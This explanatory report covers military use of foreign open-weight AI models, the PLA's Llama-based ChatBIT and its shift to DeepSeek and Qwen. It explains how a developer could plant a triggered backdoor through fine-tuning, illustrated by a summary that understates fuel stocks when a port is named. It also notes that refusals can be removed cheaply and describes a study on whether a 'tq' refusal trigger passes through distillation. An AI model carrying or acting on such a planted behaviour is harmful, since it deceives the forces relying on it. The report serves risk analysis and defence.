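# Foreign open-weight AI models in military use and the risk of planted behaviours

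## What the user of a downloaded model can and cannot inspect

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the finished model for anyone, including a foreign army, to download and run. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Chinese military researchers have also built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. The United States and some of its allies now restrict DeepSeek and other Chinese models in government, partly because they fear that a rival state could arrange for a harmful behaviour to be hidden in a model before its release.

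An armed force that downloads a capable model from a company in a rival state has the whole model on its own disks, and nobody can take it back. But the force still knows little about the model because of what the file contains.

### What is in the download

The downloaded file contains weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model responds. A program converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model can be written as a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the text so far and $\theta$ is the weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes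 simulated network attack*. At one byte per weight, they would take up 2.8 terabytes.

Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. In pre-training, the developer starts from random weights, runs a huge amount of text through the model, and after each batch slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the real next token more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions or refusals of dangerous requests. This later training can change the model a great deal. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai credits every gain over the previous version to further training of the same base model, and says that the model's skill at cyber attack grew faster than the company had expected.

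Even a developer who chose all the training data can misjudge what the training will produce. The user of a downloaded model is in a much worse position to predict its behaviour, because developers usually don't release the data and the weights contain no record of which examples produced them.

People often call such models open source, which is misleading. Open-source software comes with instructions that a programmer can read line by line. If a program lets in anyone who types a certain password, some line compares the input with that password, and a patient reviewer can find it. Most Chinese labs publish source code along with the weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), but that code only lays out how to do the multiplications, and it would be the same if the model had learned something quite different. What the model does with a given sentence depends on the weights, and no one can yet translate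 those trillions of numbers into a list of what the model will do.

Suppose a supply staff uses a downloaded model to summarise fuel reports. The summaries are accurate for months, except that the model understates the stocks when a report mentions one particular port. If someone deliberately trained the model to do this and concealed it from the user, it is a planted behaviour, which the technical literature calls a backdoor. The port's name is its trigger, the input that switches it on. The developer could plant the behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning, by including reports that mention the port, each paired with a summary that gives low figures. The model would contain no line of code with a rule about the port, which conventional software would need to do the same thing.

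Users can check whether a model's files have been altered and what format they are in. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it verifies model files with cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and if it matches the one the developer published, nobody altered the file on its way to the user. A secure format holds only numbers, whereas some older formats can carry program code that runs when the user opens the file. These are sensible precautions against a third party who tampers with the model, but they don't protect against a malicious developer, because a matching hash only confirms that the user received the file the developer published.

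DoorDash also treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which comes closer to addressing the problem. The user can test the model on any input, as often as it likes, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{10} = 10^{50}$ different texts only ten tokens long. Any test is therefore a small sample, and whoever picked the trigger could have picked one that tests were unlikely to include.

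### Three places to run the same model

Much of the public argument about Chinese AI concerns apps and websites, which differ from downloadable models. The same model weights can run on the developer's servers, a domestic company's servers, or a network with no outside connection.

| Where the model runs | Who sees the prompts | Who can change the model | What remains of the developer's influence |
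|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's app or hosted service | The developer, and any government that can compel it | The developer, at any time | The training, plus filters, hidden instructions, logs and updates |
| A domestic company's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company | The training |
| The user's own closed network | The user | The user | The training |

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that DeepSeek's user data covertly reaches the ruling party (The Washington Times, 2025). The allegation concerns the hosted service, so it matters a great deal to an officer who types a troop movement into the app but doesn't apply to a copy of the weights running on an American server.

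Test results for downloaded weights may not apply to the developer's own service. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, downloaded Z.ai's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI warned that results might differ if the model were tested through the developer's service, especially on security and safeguards. A clean result on the weights therefore does not guarantee a clean result on the service, and bad behaviour in the service may come from something the developer has added around the model.

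If a domestic host runs the model, the user's prompts stay in the country. Because the weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that can. But the user then has to trust the host. The post *How far behind are open models* raises the possibility that some hosts run a degraded copy, which would make open models look weaker in tests than they are. CAISI guarded against this when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran the model with 8-bit numbers instead of the original 16-bit ones, because the developer, Z.ai, seems to serve it that way, and checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks.

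A closed network also removes the host, so nobody outside the force sees prompts or alters the model. The copy that the force tested in January is the one it uses in June, whereas a hosted model can change overnight.

The last column of the table shows the problem, because the entry for the closed network is the same as the entry for the domestic host. Disconnecting the model from outside networks prevents leaks to the developer and silent updates, but it does not change the weights. In the fuel example, the port's name would still trigger the false summary without any signal from abroad, because the name appears in the force's own paperwork.

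### Why armed forces want the weights

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most users to accept that bargain. Their classified networks have no connection to the internet, so analysts working on them cannot reach an ordinary hosted service. A ship keeping radio silence or a drone under jamming cannot reach one either. Some vendors of closed models will install a copy inside a government's secure cloud, but they keep control of the weights and set the terms.

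A company that hosts a model can forbid certain uses, raise the price, retire the version around which a headquarters has built its procedures, or drop the customer. A force that holds the weights avoids these risks, at least for the copy it already has. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote in a joint report of November 2026 that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could keep an army from getting the next model, but they cannot disable a copy it has already downloaded.

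A general-purpose model may also handle a force's abbreviations, report formats and equipment lists badly. The force can fix much of this by fine-tuning the model on its own documents, without showing them to a vendor. Businesses also value this freedom to adapt a model. Airbnb told the House investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Uren.

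Customisation can include removing a model's refusals, which a military unit that attacks computer networks would want to do if the model declined to help. CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, and the House Homeland Security Committee says that doing so for Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. That figure does not extend to planted behaviours. The user knows what a refusal looks like and can provoke one at will, but can do neither for a behaviour whose trigger it has never seen.

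Cost is probably the weakest military reason for using a foreign open-weight model, though it is a major one for companies. According to the House report that Uren describes, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but that figure compares prices for hosted access, and the investigators did not evaluate the cost of self-hosting. Kimi K3 is free to download, but a force that wanted to run it on a closed network would need about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights at one byte per weight.

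### How good the models are, and how common

This matters mainly because the open models are good, and the best of them are Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June 2026, with overall capabilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Other estimates of the lag fall on both sides of that. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December, gives six and a half months for China's best models. The engineer Sebastian Raschka gets two to six months by using one fixed version of an index, according to a Japanese summary of his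 tracking in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. On his measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in early December, matched a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Gaps given as percentages can mislead more than those given in months. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models just 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench ranking, yet only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on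 an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. It suggests that the lag could widen to nine months as Washington closes loopholes in chip rental and American labs make it harder to train on their models' outputs. Taken together, these sources suggest a lag of about half a year, with a real chance that it grows.

Cyber attack has the most direct military use of the skills that evaluators measure closely. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the most capable closed models, while earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in what models get done. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026),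 Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to the site's spring 2026 report, as cited in 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Luong counts more than 100,000 models there that others have made from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models, 60 per cent of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Worldwide, Chinese models handled 86.74 trillion of the service's 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, and American models handled 18.97 trillion, according to OpenRouter figures reported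 in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* by Global Times, a Chinese state-run paper.

These counts all come from public platforms, which attract customers who shop around on price. Uren points out that a company running a model on its own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records. An armed force that copies a model onto a classified network leaves even less trace, just a single download, perhaps by a contractor, perhaps of a derivative under another name.

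## Chinese military researchers' use of Llama and what followed

The best-documented case of military researchers adapting a rival country's open-weight model is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers built from Llama, a model from the American company Meta. The six researchers, two of them from the research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published a paper about it in June 2024. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, both reported on the paper on 1 November 2024. By then PLA researchers were already trying out Chinese models as well, and in 2025 and 2026 the PLA shifted heavily towards DeepSeek, Qwen and other domestic models in its purchasing notices.

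### The ChatBIT paper

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama for open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. They argued that existing language models made up too many facts for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet to use as training data. They published the work as *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

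Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and Li Yugang worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably gave ChatBIT its name. Wei Shunping worked at Minzu University of China. The two PLA authors came from the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. Geng Guotong worked in its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei in its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The project had a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation, a civilian fund.

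Reports disagree about which Llama model the team used. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times, named Llama 2 13B, while The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls the base model a version of Llama 2 but says Meta introduced it in early 2023 and trained it on a trillion tokens. Those details fit the first Llama, because Llama 2 came out in July 2023. The ChatBIT paper's abstract uses "LLaMA-13B", with the capitals that Meta used for the first version. ChatBIT was therefore almost certainly built on the first Llama, which was sixteen months old when the paper appeared.

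The model was also small, with 13 billion weights compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip.

Adapting a model of this size is cheap. Cheung, who cites the ChatBIT paper on the point, describes a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the downloaded weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses

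$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. In a 13-billion-weight Llama a typical $W$ has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If $B$ is eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, which is a common choice, the two together hold 81,920 numbers, about 0.3 per cent as many. The trainer adjusts only those, and every number in $W$ stays as Meta set it.

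### The claim of 90 per cent of GPT-4

Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. Many readers instead saw the stronger claim that ChatBIT itself was about 90 per cent as good as GPT-4, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* later put in its headline.

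Cheung's account shows that the figure belongs to Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that the academic group LMSYS had also made from Llama 13B and that Zhang and colleagues compared with ChatBIT. The figure is misreported even for Vicuna. In March 2023 LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had about 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT, which then normally ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. GPT-4 was used only to grade the chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and LMSYS itself called the evaluation "non-scientific".

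The comparison between ChatBIT and Vicuna tells us little about military usefulness either. Zhang and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE, two standard families of scores that measure how many words and phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer that someone prepared in advance. In its basic form, ROUGE for phrases of $n$ words is

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{phrases of } n \text{ words in the reference that also occur in the answer}}{\text{all phrases of } n \text{ words in the reference}}.$$

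If the reference answer is "the brigade has 40 tanks" and the model's answer is "the brigade has 400 tanks", four of the five words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.8 even though the answer is wrong by a factor of ten. This is a serious weakness in a test of a model designed to prevent made-up facts.

ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher than Vicuna on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE, on scales that normally run to 100. Fine-tuning on military question-and-answer records teaches a model the vocabulary and phrasing of such answers, so a gain of this size could come from style alone. Vicuna was also a weak baseline for a test in Chinese, because it was built on Llama, whose training data included little Chinese text. Chinese researchers list this among Llama's limitations.

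In one of the paper's examples, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cyber security and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. In another, ChatBIT explained a Chinese method of rating weapons more fully than Vicuna did. Cheung takes these results as signs of a powerful model, but a few answers picked by the developers themselves are weak evidence of that.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted ChatBIT for a different reason. She told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the records were added to a model that Meta had already trained on a trillion tokens. Vicuna's makers had used only about 70,000 conversations. The small number mostly shows how little data a military laboratory has to add once another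 organisation has paid for the expensive initial training.

There is no proof that the PLA ever put ChatBIT into service. The researchers did not say whether anyone had used it, and they described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future. China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. In a press release a week later, the House Select Committee on the CCP described ChatBIT as a platform supporting the PLA with real-time intelligence and military decision-making (*Moolenaar*, 2024), which goes well beyond what the researchers had shown.

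### Other military work with Llama

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help train a program that jams enemy radar in air combat. According to Cheung, Llama chose the general jamming settings, and smaller programs made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The smaller programs learned by trial and error in a simulator that scored them, and adding Llama raised their scores by roughly 25 to 31 per cent. The researchers used their own scoring rule in the simulator, so the gain may not carry over to a real radar.

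An institute under NORINCO, the state arms manufacturer, studied using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to control simulated troops in war games. Other authors wrote about how police could use the model to summarise incident reports and sort cases, and gave the force in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, as one example. Cheung's heading refers to models "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the work he describes consists of studies and simulations.

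In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found several patent applications from PLA institutes that mention Llama. The National University of Defense Technology applied in October 2024 to patent a system in which a user asks for information about a target area and an AI agent works out which satellite data to process. The application repeatedly refers to Llama 2 and to Code Llama, a version for programming, each with seven billion weights. Haver warns that such documents do not represent official policy, and that organisations selling these tools have reasons to exaggerate.

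One of the applications came from Geng Guotong, the ChatBIT author, and colleagues at his centre. In December 2024 they proposed fine-tuning a general model to write short Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. They discussed Llama and BLOOM, a model from an international research project, as well as three Chinese models, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan.

### Why Meta could not enforce its ban

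Meta's terms forbid the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and contrary to the company's policy.

Meta had no customer account to close and no way to recall a copy held in Beijing. It could in principle sue, but it would have to persuade a Chinese court to rule against the PLA's own academy, or get an American judgment that nobody in China would enforce. It would also have to find out about the use first. Here it could, because the researchers published a paper, but a unit that wanted to hide its use of the model would not publish one.

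Meta had lost that control as early as the first Llama, and Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers". Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial work. About a week after the release, in early March 2023, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and anyone could then get them without applying.

A Meta spokesperson also said that the alleged role of one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Meta had an obvious interest in playing down the case, since some people in Washington wanted to restrict the release of open weights. But the model was outdated, and the PLA's actions over the next two years fit Meta's argument fairly well.

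On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril. Meta made a similar exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It's unclear whether the ChatBIT story prompted the decision, though arrangements with so many contractors probably took more than three days. The change made no difference to the PLA. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had mainly held back those who meant to obey it, such as American defence contractors, while the researchers who built ChatBIT used Llama despite it.

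### The PLA turns to Chinese models

Chinese models were in military products before ChatBIT appeared. DataExa, a contractor whose clients include PLA commands, said in October 2023 that the software platform behind its military model included Llama, BLOOM and ChatGLM, a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now known abroad as Z.ai). According to Haver, video from the following month indicates that the product's intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM. By September 2024, DataExa was seeking a patent on a method of fine-tuning a military model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

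ChatBIT's data came from the internet. In a patent application of October 2024, a NORINCO research academy proposed to fine-tune a military model based on ChatGLM with public sources as well as reports from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical intelligence. The model would help at every stage of intelligence work, from deciding what to collect to judging whether a finished report had been accurate. China granted the patent in May 2025.

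DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 sped up the PLA's adoption of open-weight models. *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, relays one of the first press reports, a *South China Morning Post* article about the PLA's non-combat use of DeepSeek. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, the earliest from February. Several referred to the same documents, so the true number of purchases is lower, but DeepSeek still came up much more often than ChatGLM or Qwen.

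*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters investigation by Baptista and Potkin (2025), describes a military vehicle that NORINCO unveiled in February 2025. It runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters also saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly requested DeepSeek-based tools. They add that the PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents represent a tiny share of PLA procurement.

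The most recent evidence comes from the House committees' joint report of November 2026. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes five of the PLA notices the committees cite.

| Date | Models the PLA named | What it wanted them for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | An office network, with the models adapted for local use |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work on servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
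| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Writing and checking medical records, and helping with clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range (a training network for practising attacks), with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

Most of these tasks are routine for a large organisation. Three of the notices require the models to run locally or on an internal network, so the PLA also wanted the weights for the same reasons as any other army. The cyber range is the most aggressive use listed, but it is a training facility, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

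*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analysed more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than for equipping the whole force. Like most purchasing notices, the requests show what units wanted but not whether the PLA adopted anything as a result.

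A few contractors and engineers claim actual use. The intelligence software company TRS said in its annual report for 2024 that the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology were among the customers for its open-source intelligence model, which it derived from a larger model built on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that a senior engineer at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. These sources have something to sell or promote, but their claims are specific. Together with the steady run of notices, they make it very likely that parts of the PLA now use Chinese models for routine work.

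Claims about combat deserve much more doubt. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. At that rate, the planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, which is too short for a careful assessment. Reuters could not verify the claim.

Chinese military authors have criticised DeepSeek too. Cheung and Lau report that researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy found its R1 model too big for small drones, and described V3 as more compact but less stable and prone to assigning targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek trained R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of weights, so at least some of this writing reflects a poor understanding of the models. In other evaluations, defence research institutes complained of uneven response times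 and of tests too small to prove anything.

### American models as teachers

The PLA still uses American models despite its move to Chinese ones. Reuters' *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, from July 2026, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The resulting models are usually small and run on local machines. Military-linked researchers have distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

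Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that sorts social media posts. Other projects shrank Chinese teams' own systems without using American models. The Academy of Military Science, for example, used distillation to fit a target-recognition model onto tactical hardware for simulated operations at sea.

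Some of the evidence of American models in Chinese records is ambiguous. In August 2024 a research institute of the state shipbuilder asked for a tool that could get feedback from a model through an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but the phrase may describe only a type of connection, because many other companies, including DeepSeek, let programmers connect to their models in the same format as OpenAI's.

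### What Chinese military writers fear from foreign models

In a 2025 paper from the Reuters review, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing, wrote that third-party models were unsuitable for classified information. They nevertheless had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks. Reuters reported that the code was sensitive. If so, the unit exposed some of it to an American company while trying to protect the rest.

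They worried that secrets could leak from a hosted service. In November 2023, researchers at Geng's centre at the Academy of Military Science warned more broadly that generative AI could lead to data leaks, biased values and decisions that nobody can explain. They were writing about the technology in general, and they recommended gradual adoption, better training data and human checks on the results.

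The sharpest warning about a model's American origin came in June 2024 from police academics at the People's Public Security University of China. They noted that an American company had developed ChatGPT and trained it largely on English text, and they feared that "Western capitalist values" would enter intelligence work unnoticed and weaken the party's control over it. Their concern was political bias, which would apply even if OpenAI had never considered Chinese intelligence.

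Cheung and Lau describe Chinese analysts who come closer to the idea of sabotage, fearing that the open-source parts of the DeepSeek ecosystem could expose code, leak data or allow "adversarial manipulation". Supporters of wider use respond by proposing verification, watermarks to trace the models, and stricter login checks. But DeepSeek is a Chinese model, so the adversary in these papers is presumably an outsider who tampers with it. Watermarks or login checks would do little against a developer who had planted a behaviour before release.

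PLA experts also praise DeepSeek for advancing what Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology. They have practical reasons to want this. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and DeepSeek's models run on Huawei chips. Beijing also requires approval for AI services offered to the public. The PLA could hold these views without suspecting that Meta had put something harmful in Llama, and none of the Chinese authors whom Cheung, Haver and Reuters describe accuses an American developer of planting anything harmful in a model.

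The ChatBIT paper reports no search for planted behaviours, so it could not have settled whether the model had any. The team measured how closely the model's answers matched prepared ones, and a dormant behaviour would not have changed those scores unless a test question contained its trigger. There is still no sign that Meta planted anything. Meta released the first Llama to researchers in general, sixteen months before the paper, and prohibited the team's use of it.

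The episode does show that researchers at a military academy will build on a rival's model when it is useful to them, even if its licence forbids it. Now that the best open weights are Chinese, the PLA has less reason to do this, and American and allied forces have more. A contractor working for those forces could start from Qwen or Kimi as easily as Zhang's team started from Llama.

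## What makes a model foreign

A contractor that starts from Qwen or Kimi can give the result a new name and run it in an American data centre. Some people would still call it a Chinese model and others wouldn't, because they use "foreign" in four different senses:

- the nationality of the developer, meaning the company that trained the model
- the ancestry of the weights, meaning whose model, if any, the developer started from
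- the source of the training data, including text that other models wrote
- the place where the model runs

American procurement bans mostly go by the developer. The four senses often give different answers for the same model.

| Model | Who trained it last | Whose weights it started from | Notable training data | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten, Japan | Reportedly DeepSeek's | Rakuten's Japanese and English data | Anywhere |
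| Qwen-Sea-Lion | AI Singapore | Alibaba's | Southeast Asian text | Anywhere |
| Composer 2 | Anysphere, United States | Moonshot's | Program code | Servers chosen by Anysphere |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama | DeepSeek, China | Meta's | Answers from DeepSeek's R1 | Anywhere |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Its own | Answers from Anthropic's Claude, according to US agencies | Anywhere |

Where a model runs affects the risk of leaks and silent updates, but not what the weights already contain. The developer's nationality matters because a government can pressure companies within its borders. But several companies may have trained the same weights in turn, and any of them could have planted a behaviour. Training data is the vaguest of the four tests, since every large model learns from web pages written in many countries.

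### Models built on another company's weights

The Japanese online retailer Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March, calling it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). It developed the model under GENIAC, a programme promoted by the Japanese economy ministry. On the download page, Rakuten (2026) says the model has 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active for each token. It credits "the best from the open-source community" but doesn't mention DeepSeek.

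Within a day, according to the technology blog KOCPC, developers had opened the configuration file of Rakuten's model and found the model type "deepseek_v3". The number of layers and the other dimensions also matched DeepSeek V3, which was very probably the starting point. KOCPC goes too far in calling the Japanese model a mere repackaging, because Rakuten says it fine-tuned the model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* also concludes that Rakuten started from DeepSeek V3, and adds that the Japanese lab Abeja built another GENIAC model on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese ministry that chose either model because it was domestic would be running weights that a Chinese company had trained first.

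Singapore's Sea-Lion has kept its name while the models it is built on have changed. Earlier versions started from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that the new version started from Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, and the joint project added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about 0.3 per cent as many. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM* advertised the connection.

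The Western case is Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere built on Kimi K2.5 for its Cursor tool. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed it for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pre-training, which is a narrower measure.

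Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same base. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained the Kimi weights further on a large body of code, then let the model practise in a simulated version of the coding tool and rewarded it for good results. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share of the computing at 85 per cent.

These percentages show that Cursor did substantial work of its own, but they don't measure how much of Kimi is left. Cursor started with all of Moonshot's weights and adjusted them through further training. If Moonshot had planted a behaviour in Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 would have started with it too. Only experiments can show how much further training it takes to remove such a behaviour.

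Compressing a model, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, also starts from the developer's weights. So does merging, in which someone combines two related models, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2).$$

Averaging the weights of two parent models may weaken a behaviour that only one of them has. It protects much less against a behaviour that both inherited from the same base model, because both contribute it.

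### Models trained on another model's answers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had distilled from its own R1 model, meaning it had fine-tuned them on R1's answers. Llama is American, but DeepSeek trained these versions last and could have planted a behaviour by adding suitable examples to the training data. A buyer who checked only that the weights came from Meta would overlook DeepSeek, which had the best opportunity to plant one.

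An American company could instead have collected R1's answers and trained Llama on them itself. DeepSeek would then never have handled the student model's weights and could have influenced it only through the answers. If those answers repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, the student can learn that position from the text. A behaviour that appears only after a trigger is harder to pass on this way.

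The simplest form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's text, as if a person had written it. A fuller form also trains it to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after the text $x$, training reduces

$$\sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_T(v \mid x)}{p_S(v \mid x)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero only when the two models agree completely. The fuller form is easiest with an open-weight teacher, because a company selling access to a closed model usually returns only text. AI Singapore used it for a later Sea-Lion model, which started from a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and learned from a larger Qwen with 397 billion.

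Either way, the student learns only from the prompts in its training set. If the trigger never appears in those prompts, and the teacher otherwise acts just like a clean model, the student has no planted behaviour to copy.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor passes from a teacher model to a student trained on its answers. In *Inherited or Learned?*, they trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing the meaningless string "tq". Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, and they trained a smaller model from the same family on the answers. They measured whether the student had learned that specific trigger by subtracting its average refusal rate on six similar strings, such as "zx", from its refusal rate on "tq". When no training prompt contained "tq", the difference was within 0.004 of zero in all three families, so the backdoor had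 not passed on.

When 150 of the 3,000 prompts ended in "tq", the students refused 95 to 97 per cent of new requests with that ending. For Qwen, 60 such prompts were too few. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, 150 might also be enough in a much larger training set.

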